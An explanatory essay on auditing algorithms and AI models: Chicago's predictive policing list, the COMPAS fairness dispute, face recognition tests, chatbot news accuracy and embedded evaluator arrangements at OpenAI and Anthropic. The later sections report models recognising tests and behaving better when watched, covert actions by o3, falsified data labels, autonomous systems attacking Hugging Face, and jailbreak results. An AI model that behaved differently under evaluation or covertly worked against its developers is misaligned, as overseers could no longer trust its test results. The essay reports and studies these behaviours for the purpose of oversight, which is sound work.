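Chicago police used a model to predict which people, rather than which places, would be involved in shootings. In March 2013 they put 426 residents on a Strategic Subject List. The first version of the model identified people whom police had arrested with a future homicide victim, or with an associate of one, and estimated each person's risk of being killed.

The department opened its records to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. For *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) had data on 873,281 people with arrest records, including their risk scores, and interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 police districts. The police would not assign people to the list at random, so the researchers compared those on it with others who had similar scores and histories.

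Being on the list had no measurable effect on whether someone became the victim of a shooting or homicide. This may not reflect a flaw in the model, because headquarters gave commanders almost no guidance on what to do with the names. Most commanders told their officers to make contact with the people listed, and contact did increase.

Police were also 2.88 times as likely to arrest someone on the list for a shooting as a similar person who was not on it, though this figure rests on only nine arrests of people on the list. The department said this was because officers used the list to look for suspects after a shooting. If so, an auditor who checked the list against later arrests would have credited the model with predicting arrests that the list had helped to cause.

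Records of deaths are better outcome data for this purpose because police have much less influence over who appears in them. Chicago had 405 homicides in the following year, and three of the victims were on the list. Three deaths among 426 people is a far higher rate than the city's average, but more than 99 per cent of those listed were not killed. The developers, at the Illinois Institute of Technology, later said that a newer version had done much better, and that 29 per cent of the 400 people it ranked highest were involved in gun violence within 18 months.

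The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions 2 to 5 of the models. When RAND published its study of version 1, the department announced that it was already using version 5.

By July 2018 almost 400,000 people had a score, because the model covered everyone police had arrested in the previous four years. Someone arrested for a minor driving offence could have a score, while a person with a gunshot wound and no arrests had none. An arrest raised a person's score even if a court had acquitted them. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. One district commander thought about 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data listed only 16.3 per cent as confirmed members.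 Senior staff told the inspectors that no outside agency could see the scores, although the county sheriff's office had been using them since 2015.

The inspectors found these faults with outside-the-box access: police orders, training material, emails, data and interviews, including one with Cathy O'Neil. They did not need the model's weights, and the police department did not have the model. The university team calculated the scores and sent them back, and it had still not handed over the algorithm in August 2019. The inspectors called the scores "unreliable", meaning that the data were too old and too poor to act on. They had not tested how well the scores predicted shootings, so their report does not show whether the 29 per cent figure was right. The police ended the programme in November 2019.

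### COMPAS and the two definitions of fairness

ProPublica used Florida's strong public-records laws to audit COMPAS, a score courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the Broward County sheriff provided two years of scores, which the journalists matched to court and jail records by name and date of birth. A check of 400 cases suggested that about 4 per cent of the matches were wrong.

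COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the vendor, Northpointe, labels scores above 4 as medium or high risk. ProPublica treated defendants with those scores as flagged, and counted a defendant as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged and did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
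| Not flagged and reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged and did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded in 2016 that COMPAS was biased because, among people who did not reoffend, the score was almost twice as likely to flag a Black defendant as a white one. Northpointe answered that the scores meant the same thing for both groups, since flagged defendants were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. ProPublica's own figures for positive predictive value (the share of flagged defendants who reoffended) broadly support this.

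Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are compatible. The reason is arithmetic. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend, and let FNR be the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. In a group of *N* people, the score correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR). For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, FPR:

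FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The later version of the paper, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), states that if two groups have different base rates, an imperfect score with the same positive predictive value (PPV) for each group cannot also have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across the groups. Two invented groups of 1,000 people show why.

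| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 160 |
| PPV | 60% | 60% |
| FNR | 40% | 40% |
| FPR | 200 of 500, or 40% | 160 of 600, or 27% |

The score catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in either group, but people in group A who do not reoffend are much more likely to be flagged than those in the other group. A court could lower group A's false positive rate to 27 per cent while keeping its PPV at 60 per cent, but the score would then catch only 40 per cent of that group's reoffenders.

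In Broward County the base rates of reoffending were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Putting ProPublica's counts into the formula gives the false positive rates it reported, 45 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants. The difference in base rates explains only part of this gap. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than white reoffenders, 72 per cent against 52, and flagging more people produced more false positives.

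Both sides' figures could therefore be right. A person who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge wants a given score to mean the same thing for every defendant. A court could not have determined which matters more by getting further access to COMPAS.

ProPublica published its data, which allowed other researchers to find a mistake in it. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica applied the two-year cut-off incorrectly, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The error affected the positive predictive value (PPV) but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

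### What the secrecy of COMPAS left unsettled

ProPublica also used a regression to adjust for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, and found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. Whether COMPAS itself treated race, or something closely related to it, as a sign of risk depends on its formula. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that Northpointe disclosed some of the inputs, including education and employment, but kept the calculations secret.

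Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the formula. Northpointe's documentation describes a weighted sum in which the score falls by a fixed amount for each year of age. The researchers plotted defendants' raw scores against their ages and examined the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier arrests and no other risk factors. These lowest scores would form a straight line if the documentation was right, but they fell more slowly at older ages. The score for general reoffending fell by about 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

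Black defendants in the data were younger on average, so a regression that adjusts poorly for age can attribute to race a difference that is due to age. Rudin and colleagues say ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age. ProPublica's published results use three age bands instead, but the middle one runs from 25 to 45, so the problem could still arise. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect from the COMPAS score, adding race hardly improved their predictions of the remainder. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly, if at all, after accounting for age and criminal history.

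Their conclusion is also uncertain because the COMPAS questionnaire supplies 137 inputs, and the researchers had none of the answers to 22 questions about work, education and drug use. One question asks how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, and the answer could act as a proxy for class or race. Only Northpointe could check the reconstruction. The weights of this fairly simple model would have helped a great deal by showing readers how much each answer counted, although readers would still have had to choose a definition of fairness.

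Secrecy also makes mistakes in individual scores hard to correct. If clerks entered 1 per cent of the 137 inputs wrongly, about three forms in four would contain at least one error. After being refused parole, a prisoner named Glenn Rodríguez found an error on his form. He could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score. Rudin and colleagues also found people with long criminal records and the lowest possible score. They suspected missing or mistyped data, but without the formula they could not rule out a legitimate reason for the low scores. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) adds that secret scores may violate defendants' right to due process, the legal guarantee of fair treatment by the state.

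### Arrests as a measure of crime

All these studies of COMPAS treat an arrest as proof of reoffending, but arrests are a biased record of crime. In Homewood, Alabama, The Markup found that police arrested Black people for cannabis offences at 50 times the rate of white people, although national surveys show similar drug use across races. Cannabis is an extreme example, but any gap between groups in the chance of arrest will distort an audit that relies on arrest records.

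Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 500 who reoffend. Police arrest 80 per cent of the reoffenders in the first group and 60 per cent in the second, so the records show 400 and 300 reoffenders. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would have no false positives or missed cases when checked against these records, so it would satisfy both ProPublica's and Northpointe's definitions of fairness. Yet it would flag a third more people in the first group than in the second, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. It would also miss 200 reoffenders in the second group and only 100 in the first.

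Using arrests to measure crime is a mistake similar to using medical spending to measure illness, but it is harder to correct. Obermeyer and colleagues could turn to blood tests and diagnoses, but no complete record of crime exists. Surveys of victims or drug users give an independent estimate for a country, but they are usually too small to check a single neighbourhood and do not show whether a particular defendant reoffended. Chicago's inspectors recommended treating arrests that end in conviction differently from those that do not. That would filter out some false accusations but would not add offences for which police never arrested anyone. Outcomes are also missing for defendants whom judges keep in jail, who have little chance to reoffend, so nobody learns whether their high scores were right.

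Auditors can reduce the problem by choosing crimes that come to light regardless of how police patrol, such as homicide. But these crimes are rare, so the statistics are weak, as with the three deaths in RAND's study.

### Face recognition, where testers know the answer

Police also use software that compares a photograph of a suspect with a database of faces. Testers can measure its errors much more reliably, because they know who is in each photograph.

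The best-known audit in this field, *Gender Shades* by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018), used ordinary commercial access. It tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that predict a person's gender from a photograph. The test used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by gender and skin tone. The services misclassified between 21 and 35 per cent of darker-skinned women, but less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. An average over all the photographs would have hidden most of this gap.

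Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error in the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit had improved, while the two newly added companies had error rates close to those found in the first audit. This is good evidence that publicity led companies to fix their software, although two companies are a small comparison group. The repeat audit used the same photographs, so it does not show how far the improvement extended to other faces. Guessing gender is also a different task from identifying a suspect, and neither audit measured how often police software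 identifies the wrong person.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software that developers submit. It runs the software on government photographs that the developers have not seen, which makes it hard to prepare for the test. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka reported results for 189 algorithms and more than 18 million images. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100, though some algorithms showed much smaller gaps. NIST found this without access to the algorithms' weights. But a police force may use an older version of a product than the one NIST tested, or set a different threshold.

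In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm that police used to search the Police National Database, and its results came out in December 2025. At a low match threshold, searches for people who were not in the database wrongly returned a match 0.04 per cent of the time for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. For Black women, the figure was 9.9 per cent.

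A higher threshold reduced the disparity. According to the Guardian, police leaders ordered the increase in September 2024, after learning of the laboratory's findings, but reversed it a month later because forces complained that they were losing leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent. Some of the lost matches may have been correct, but at the lower threshold most of the harm from false matches fell on Black and Asian people. The public did not learn of the test until more than a year later.

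## Outside audits of chatbots and the access companies allow

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot the way testers check face recognition, by using questions whose answers they already know. Other faults are harder to find this way because they may appear only in rare situations, or may not appear when the chatbot detects a test. In 2026 several outside organisations therefore sought to work inside the companies that build the most capable models. Some were given access, but how much they should see is still disputed.

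### Journalists mark the answers

In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, tested how well chatbots report the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They rated more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

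| What the journalists found | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| A serious sourcing problem, such as a missing or misleading source | 31% |
| A major accuracy problem, such as an invented detail or outdated information | 20% |

Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. Fewer than half of the answers with a significant problem had a major accuracy problem, so the 45 per cent figure is not an error rate. The journalists were also judging products that compete with their employers for readers, although they applied much the same standards that editors apply to news reports.

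The broadcasters needed only black-box access to find a serious fault in products that millions of people use, but they could not explain it. To answer a question about the news, a chatbot typically searches the web, picks some pages and passes their text to the language model, which writes the reply. When ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death, it may have answered from old training data without searching, found an out-of-date page, or misread a correct one. Each cause needs a different fix, and an auditor would need the company's logs to tell them apart. The results also describe the chatbots of mid-2025, which the companies have since replaced.

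### Two rivals test each other

That summer OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August. Each gave the other access through its API, the interface that programmers use, but did not share its models' weights. Both also relaxed some of the filters that normally surround a model. Relaxing the filters partly answered one of Casper and colleagues' objections to black-box audits, that a filter can hide what the model behind it would do.

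According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, models that reason at length were generally good at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, which simulated long conversations about high-stakes situations, OpenAI's o3 did better than Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not write out reasoning first, were more likely to help with misuse. In OpenAI's tests of factual knowledge, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more mistakes.

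These results do not rank the companies' models fairly, because a company that has used a test on its own models during development has had a chance to fix the faults it exposes, and its rival has not. The exercise is better evidence that a second team thinks of different tests. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that no single group can explore all the useful scenarios, which is an argument for having many reviewers.

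Rival companies have the expertise and computing power that most outside auditors lack, but competition can complicate their audits. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and change its behaviour accordingly. A company that recognises an auditor's queries can clean up its answers, as Meta did with the Japanese regulators' searches. A model with evaluation awareness can do the same without its developer's help or knowledge.

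The clearest sign that a model suspects it is being tested is a remark in its chain of thought that it may be in a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports such remarks from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. Apollo tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers in pursuit of some other goal). A remark about tests does not prove that the model would otherwise have behaved differently, so Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning and measured how often it then took a covert action.

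| Edit to the model's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove thoughts about being in a test | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Insert thoughts about being in a test | 24.5% | 18.6% |

The starting rates differ, so the rows cannot be compared with each other, but in both edits the model behaved better when its reasoning mentioned a test. An ordinary user could not have run this experiment, because chatbots do not let users rewrite the model's reasoning.

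A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview for this unspoken awareness and, according to Apollo Research, found signs of it 6.5 per cent of the time, against 0.8 per cent for spoken awareness. When Anthropic suppressed the activation patterns linked to recognising a test, in that model and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume that evaluation awareness affects any black-box result, and that they need access to the model's internals to measure and reduce that awareness.

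When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it had only three days with the model and could see its chain of thought on two of them. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also wrote about being in a test in 41 to 51 per cent of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rate of falsification was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

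A rough calculation suggests that the test awareness Astra wrote down cannot by itself explain the fall. Suppose Astra never falsifies labels when it suspects a test, and otherwise does so at a fixed rate. If it suspected a test in 51 per cent of runs, the fixed rate would be 0.17/0.49, or about 0.35 per cent, which is still tiny. To hide a rate of 36 per cent, it would have to suspect a test in 99.5 per cent of runs and leave that suspicion out of its text in nearly half of them. Evaluators worry about this unwritten awareness, which they cannot measure from the text.

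Apollo uses "white-box" loosely. The minimum access it asks for includes activations and retraining, but also raw chains of thought and versions of a model with fewer safeguards, which are closer to grey-box access. It also wants outside evaluators to get the same kinds of access that a company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it is one of the organisations that would get the access. Anthropic's experiments still support it, because altering models' internal activity changed their behaviour. It is less certain that outsiders could reliably detect a model that is hiding something. In the auditing game on sandbagging, a second team with white-box tools could not do so.

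### Scales for audits and for access

Terms such as "deep access" are too vague for a contract or a law, and researchers have proposed two scales to replace them. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels range from a time-limited examination of particular systems at the first to continuous checks of the company at the fourth, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The researchers recommend the first level as a baseline for companies at the leading edge and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The higher levels depend partly on techniques that nobody has yet developed.

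*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to grade the access that auditors receive. It responds to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate access" without defining it.

| Proposed level | Access to the model | Information about the model |
|---|---|---|
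| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive |

The time allowed is separate from the access levels, and Apollo's three days with Astra show why it should be. The levels would make it easier for evaluators to state what they had to work with. But the levels fit open-weight models poorly, because white-box access to those models often comes with very little information.

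High access does not guarantee high assurance, because an auditor could have AL3 access for a week and use it to check only one minor claim. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a company's practices as well as its released products, because a model that staff use internally can cause harm before any customer sees it.

### From outside testing to the September pledges

Until 2026 most invited evaluators tested models from outside, shortly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company has given independent groups early versions of its models since GPT-4 and let them apply their own methods. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that testers needed its approval before publishing and that it had the final say over its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Readers therefore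 could not assume that a system card contained everything the testers had found. The HireVue audit had the same problem, because publication went through the client.

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI agents can do, negotiated better terms for a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable models at the time, including internal ones, and to their raw chains of thought. Readers cannot see the information the companies redacted, but METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, none of it was important to its conclusions.

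Pressure for closer access grew over the summer, after autonomous systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught that incident because it arose much earlier in development. According to the paper, some of the gravest risks come from models that a company is already using internally. Such a model could, for example, interfere with the training of its successor. Whether that leads to harm also depends on the company's monitoring and on how staff respond to warnings, neither of which an evaluator can judge from the finished model alone.

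On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), says that even more prudence is needed than Anthropic had shown before. Anthropic also pledged to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise for OpenAI that day. The new term "embedded evaluator" means someone from an independent organisation who works inside a company with roughly the access of an employee.

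Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published at the end of the month, warns that the scheme may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company ignores their findings when making decisions. It proposes that developers state specific safety claims, and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them and report publicly. Such claims would give an embedded evaluation the stated standard that an audit needs, which a general invitation to look around would not provide.

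In October, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, two safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired, gave their first interview since leaving. *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well* (Roose and Newton, 2026) reports that they believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. They are not neutral, because they had their own dispute with the company, but few people outside OpenAI could know how the audit arrangements were working.

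### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations and said it would give them some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a list that includes model checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training), source code, data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

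| Organisation | What it will assess | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of its models | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
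| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and the training program adjusts its weights to favour whatever earned a reward. This stage is worth inspecting because a model can learn to exploit the scoring method, as the model in Marks and colleagues' auditing game did.

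Unlike the others, Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The work may make models safer, but O'Neil warned about combining the jobs of checking a product and helping to repair it.

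Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published the terms of its pilot assessment with OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, pays for the computing, and decides on requests for further access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report.

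The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction, because Apollo expects some of the worst risks to arise from internal use. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in an unreleased model, the committee would find out but the public would not. That is better than nobody outside the research teams knowing, but people responsible for the company would still decide what to do about it.

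Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, evaluators may publish what they learn in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they may say so. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. Readers may therefore learn that a conclusion rests on unpublished evidence without learning what that evidence was.

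### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that employees are valuable because "they tell you what you're missing". If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo's evaluators must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the organisations could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

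Apollo's rule could discourage the employees an auditor most needs, because those who think a manager is hiding a problem have little reason to speak if the company hears about the conversation first. Chicago's inspectors relied partly on interviews when they reviewed the police department's list.

OpenAI replied that it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organisations and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. Transluce had made a similar point in its own announcement, describing its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

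In early December the argument moved to what OpenAI had provided. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and said the company was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decisions while talks continued. Faisal (2026) reports both statements in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, along with a memo in which Nightingale says the access is too limited to assess the claims in Apollo's remit.

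Those claims are specific enough to check Nightingale's objection:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Records from one part of one model's training could support or undermine the first claim for that part. They would be almost no help in checking the third, which requires records of how OpenAI's staff have used its models. If Meinke's description is right and the access doesn't widen, Apollo cannot give a general verdict. Chen called the access "initial", so it may still widen, and OpenAI had always planned the assessment in two stages. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the original terms fell short of its standards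 for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo went ahead anyway, which suggests it thought partial access was worth having.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and this assessment shows more clearly what inside access can add. NPR reports that Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up the development of its models, and that the finding raised concern about how close leading companies are to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more powerful AI without much human help. Some researchers and politicians called for new regulation in response.

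Nobody could have established this by sending queries to Claude. Queries can show that a model writes good code, but a company's research may speed up much less than its programmers do, for example if experiments have to wait for computing power. To estimate the overall effect, an auditor needs to know how the company's staff work and what slows them down. The model's weights would have been the wrong thing to request, as they would have been for the spending score that Obermeyer and colleagues audited.

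This kind of estimate is less certain than a test score, because nobody can observe how fast the same company would have worked without AI. It also depends on information that Anthropic agreed to provide. The company had some reason to be open, since Amodei was arguing publicly that progress had become too fast.

### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states an important objection in its title. An evaluator can spend months in a company's offices and find little that would persuade a sceptic. Suppose Apollo read thousands of randomly chosen records of internal use and found no attempt at subversion. The rule of three would give an upper limit on how often such attempts happen without ruling them out, but that limit would not hold if OpenAI had picked the records.

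Some of the agreed terms deal with this problem better than others. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, although OpenAI agreed to the choice of run. Transluce can assess the "select" internal tests it will see, but a favourable report would not show that the other tests were equally good. Transluce's promise to list refused requests helps, because readers can then judge whether the gaps matter.

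Companies also have good reasons to limit access. Each additional person with access to a model's weights gives a thief another way to get them. In December, EconoTimes summarized a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems are highly vulnerable to hackers working for governments. Records of real conversations contain users' private information. Internal messages contain commercial plans and personnel matters unrelated to safety, and many employees cannot see all of those messages either.

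These reasons justify some restrictions more than others. Security is a good argument for screening evaluators and making them work on the company's premises and devices, as OpenAI does. Evaluators can then read activations without taking any weights out of the building. Security is a weaker argument for limiting which employees evaluators may talk to, or for confining them to one part of a training run. Confidentiality can justify removing a technical detail from a public report, but it is less clear why it should stop an evaluator from saying whether an internal model passed or failed a test. Apollo proposes that outsiders should normally get the access that in-house evaluators had. This is a reasonable starting point, since the company has already decided that people doing that job need it.

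Brookings is right that access should not count as a result, but limits on access still determine which results are possible. An evaluator who finds an attempt at subversion in a small sample has strong evidence of a problem, but needs wide access before finding no attempts means much. Narrow access therefore mainly weakens the reassuring conclusions that companies would like to publish.

### What the law requires

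All of these arrangements are voluntary, and OpenAI has used them to argue against public oversight. Faisal reports OpenAI's view that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, and that companies can keep themselves safe by hosting independent organisations. The strength of that argument depends on the access those organisations get.

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission can also examine such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. This right of access does not extend to other researchers.

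Companies that sign the EU's code of practice as a way of complying with the act take on additional duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta refused. Signatories should have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already known to be safe or no suitable evaluator comes forward. Apollo Research notes that the code counts chains of thought as part of adequate access for in-house evaluators, along with activations and other internal information where appropriate. Apollo wants EU guidelines to specify what access outside evaluators should get.

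California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how they use outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use any. OpenAI aims to meet this law and the European code with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it gives outside evaluators no right of access.

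Amodei (2026) has since asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary measures. For now, an American evaluator's rights come almost entirely from its contract with the company. If OpenAI turns down a request from Transluce, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and the board committee or tell the public, but it cannot ask a regulator in California or New York to order the company to open its files.

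## What developers disclose, and whether anyone uses it

Few evaluators will ever work inside OpenAI or Anthropic, so hospitals, police forces and most researchers have to rely on what a developer publishes about its model. This is the easiest kind of outside-the-box access to get, because nobody has to negotiate for it. Several teams have counted what the published documents contain. These counts are fairly reliable, but they don't show whether the published facts are true or whether anyone acts on them. The US government required disclosure about hospital models under a rule it has now withdrawn, and that rule provides some evidence about whether anyone uses the information.

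### A hundred questions for AI companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that build large general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 questions, called indicators. A sufficient answer earns one point. Thirty-four indicators concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. The rest concern the model itself and what happens after its release.

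The scoring is strict about detail. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the models o3 and o4-mini, gives the reason for each score. For the first indicator, on how the company acquired its data, OpenAI had written that it used public information from the internet, information from partners, and information from users and human trainers. It got no point because the scorers found the exact methods unclear. Its only point on the first 29 indicators, which cover data and computing power, was for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it.

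Companies earn points for disclosing information, even when it reflects badly on them. One indicator covers how much the people who prepare training data are paid, where they live and what protections they have. The scoring guide's example of a sufficient answer includes contract workers in Kenya paid 15,000 shillings a month. A company can also earn that point by disclosing that it does not know. The scorers have no access to the records they would need to check an answer.

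The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, averaged 78, while the other ten companies averaged about 30. Business customers can ask questions before they sign a contract, which may explain part of the difference. The difference may also reflect effort, since companies that wrote their own reports for the Index scored considerably higher than those whose information the researchers had to find themselves.

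Companies that published their model's weights did not always disclose other information. Among companies whose main model was open, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects the models have. They published many test results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so some models may have scored high partly because the test questions were in their training data.

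| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Main source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Company reports for seven; the researchers' own searches for six |

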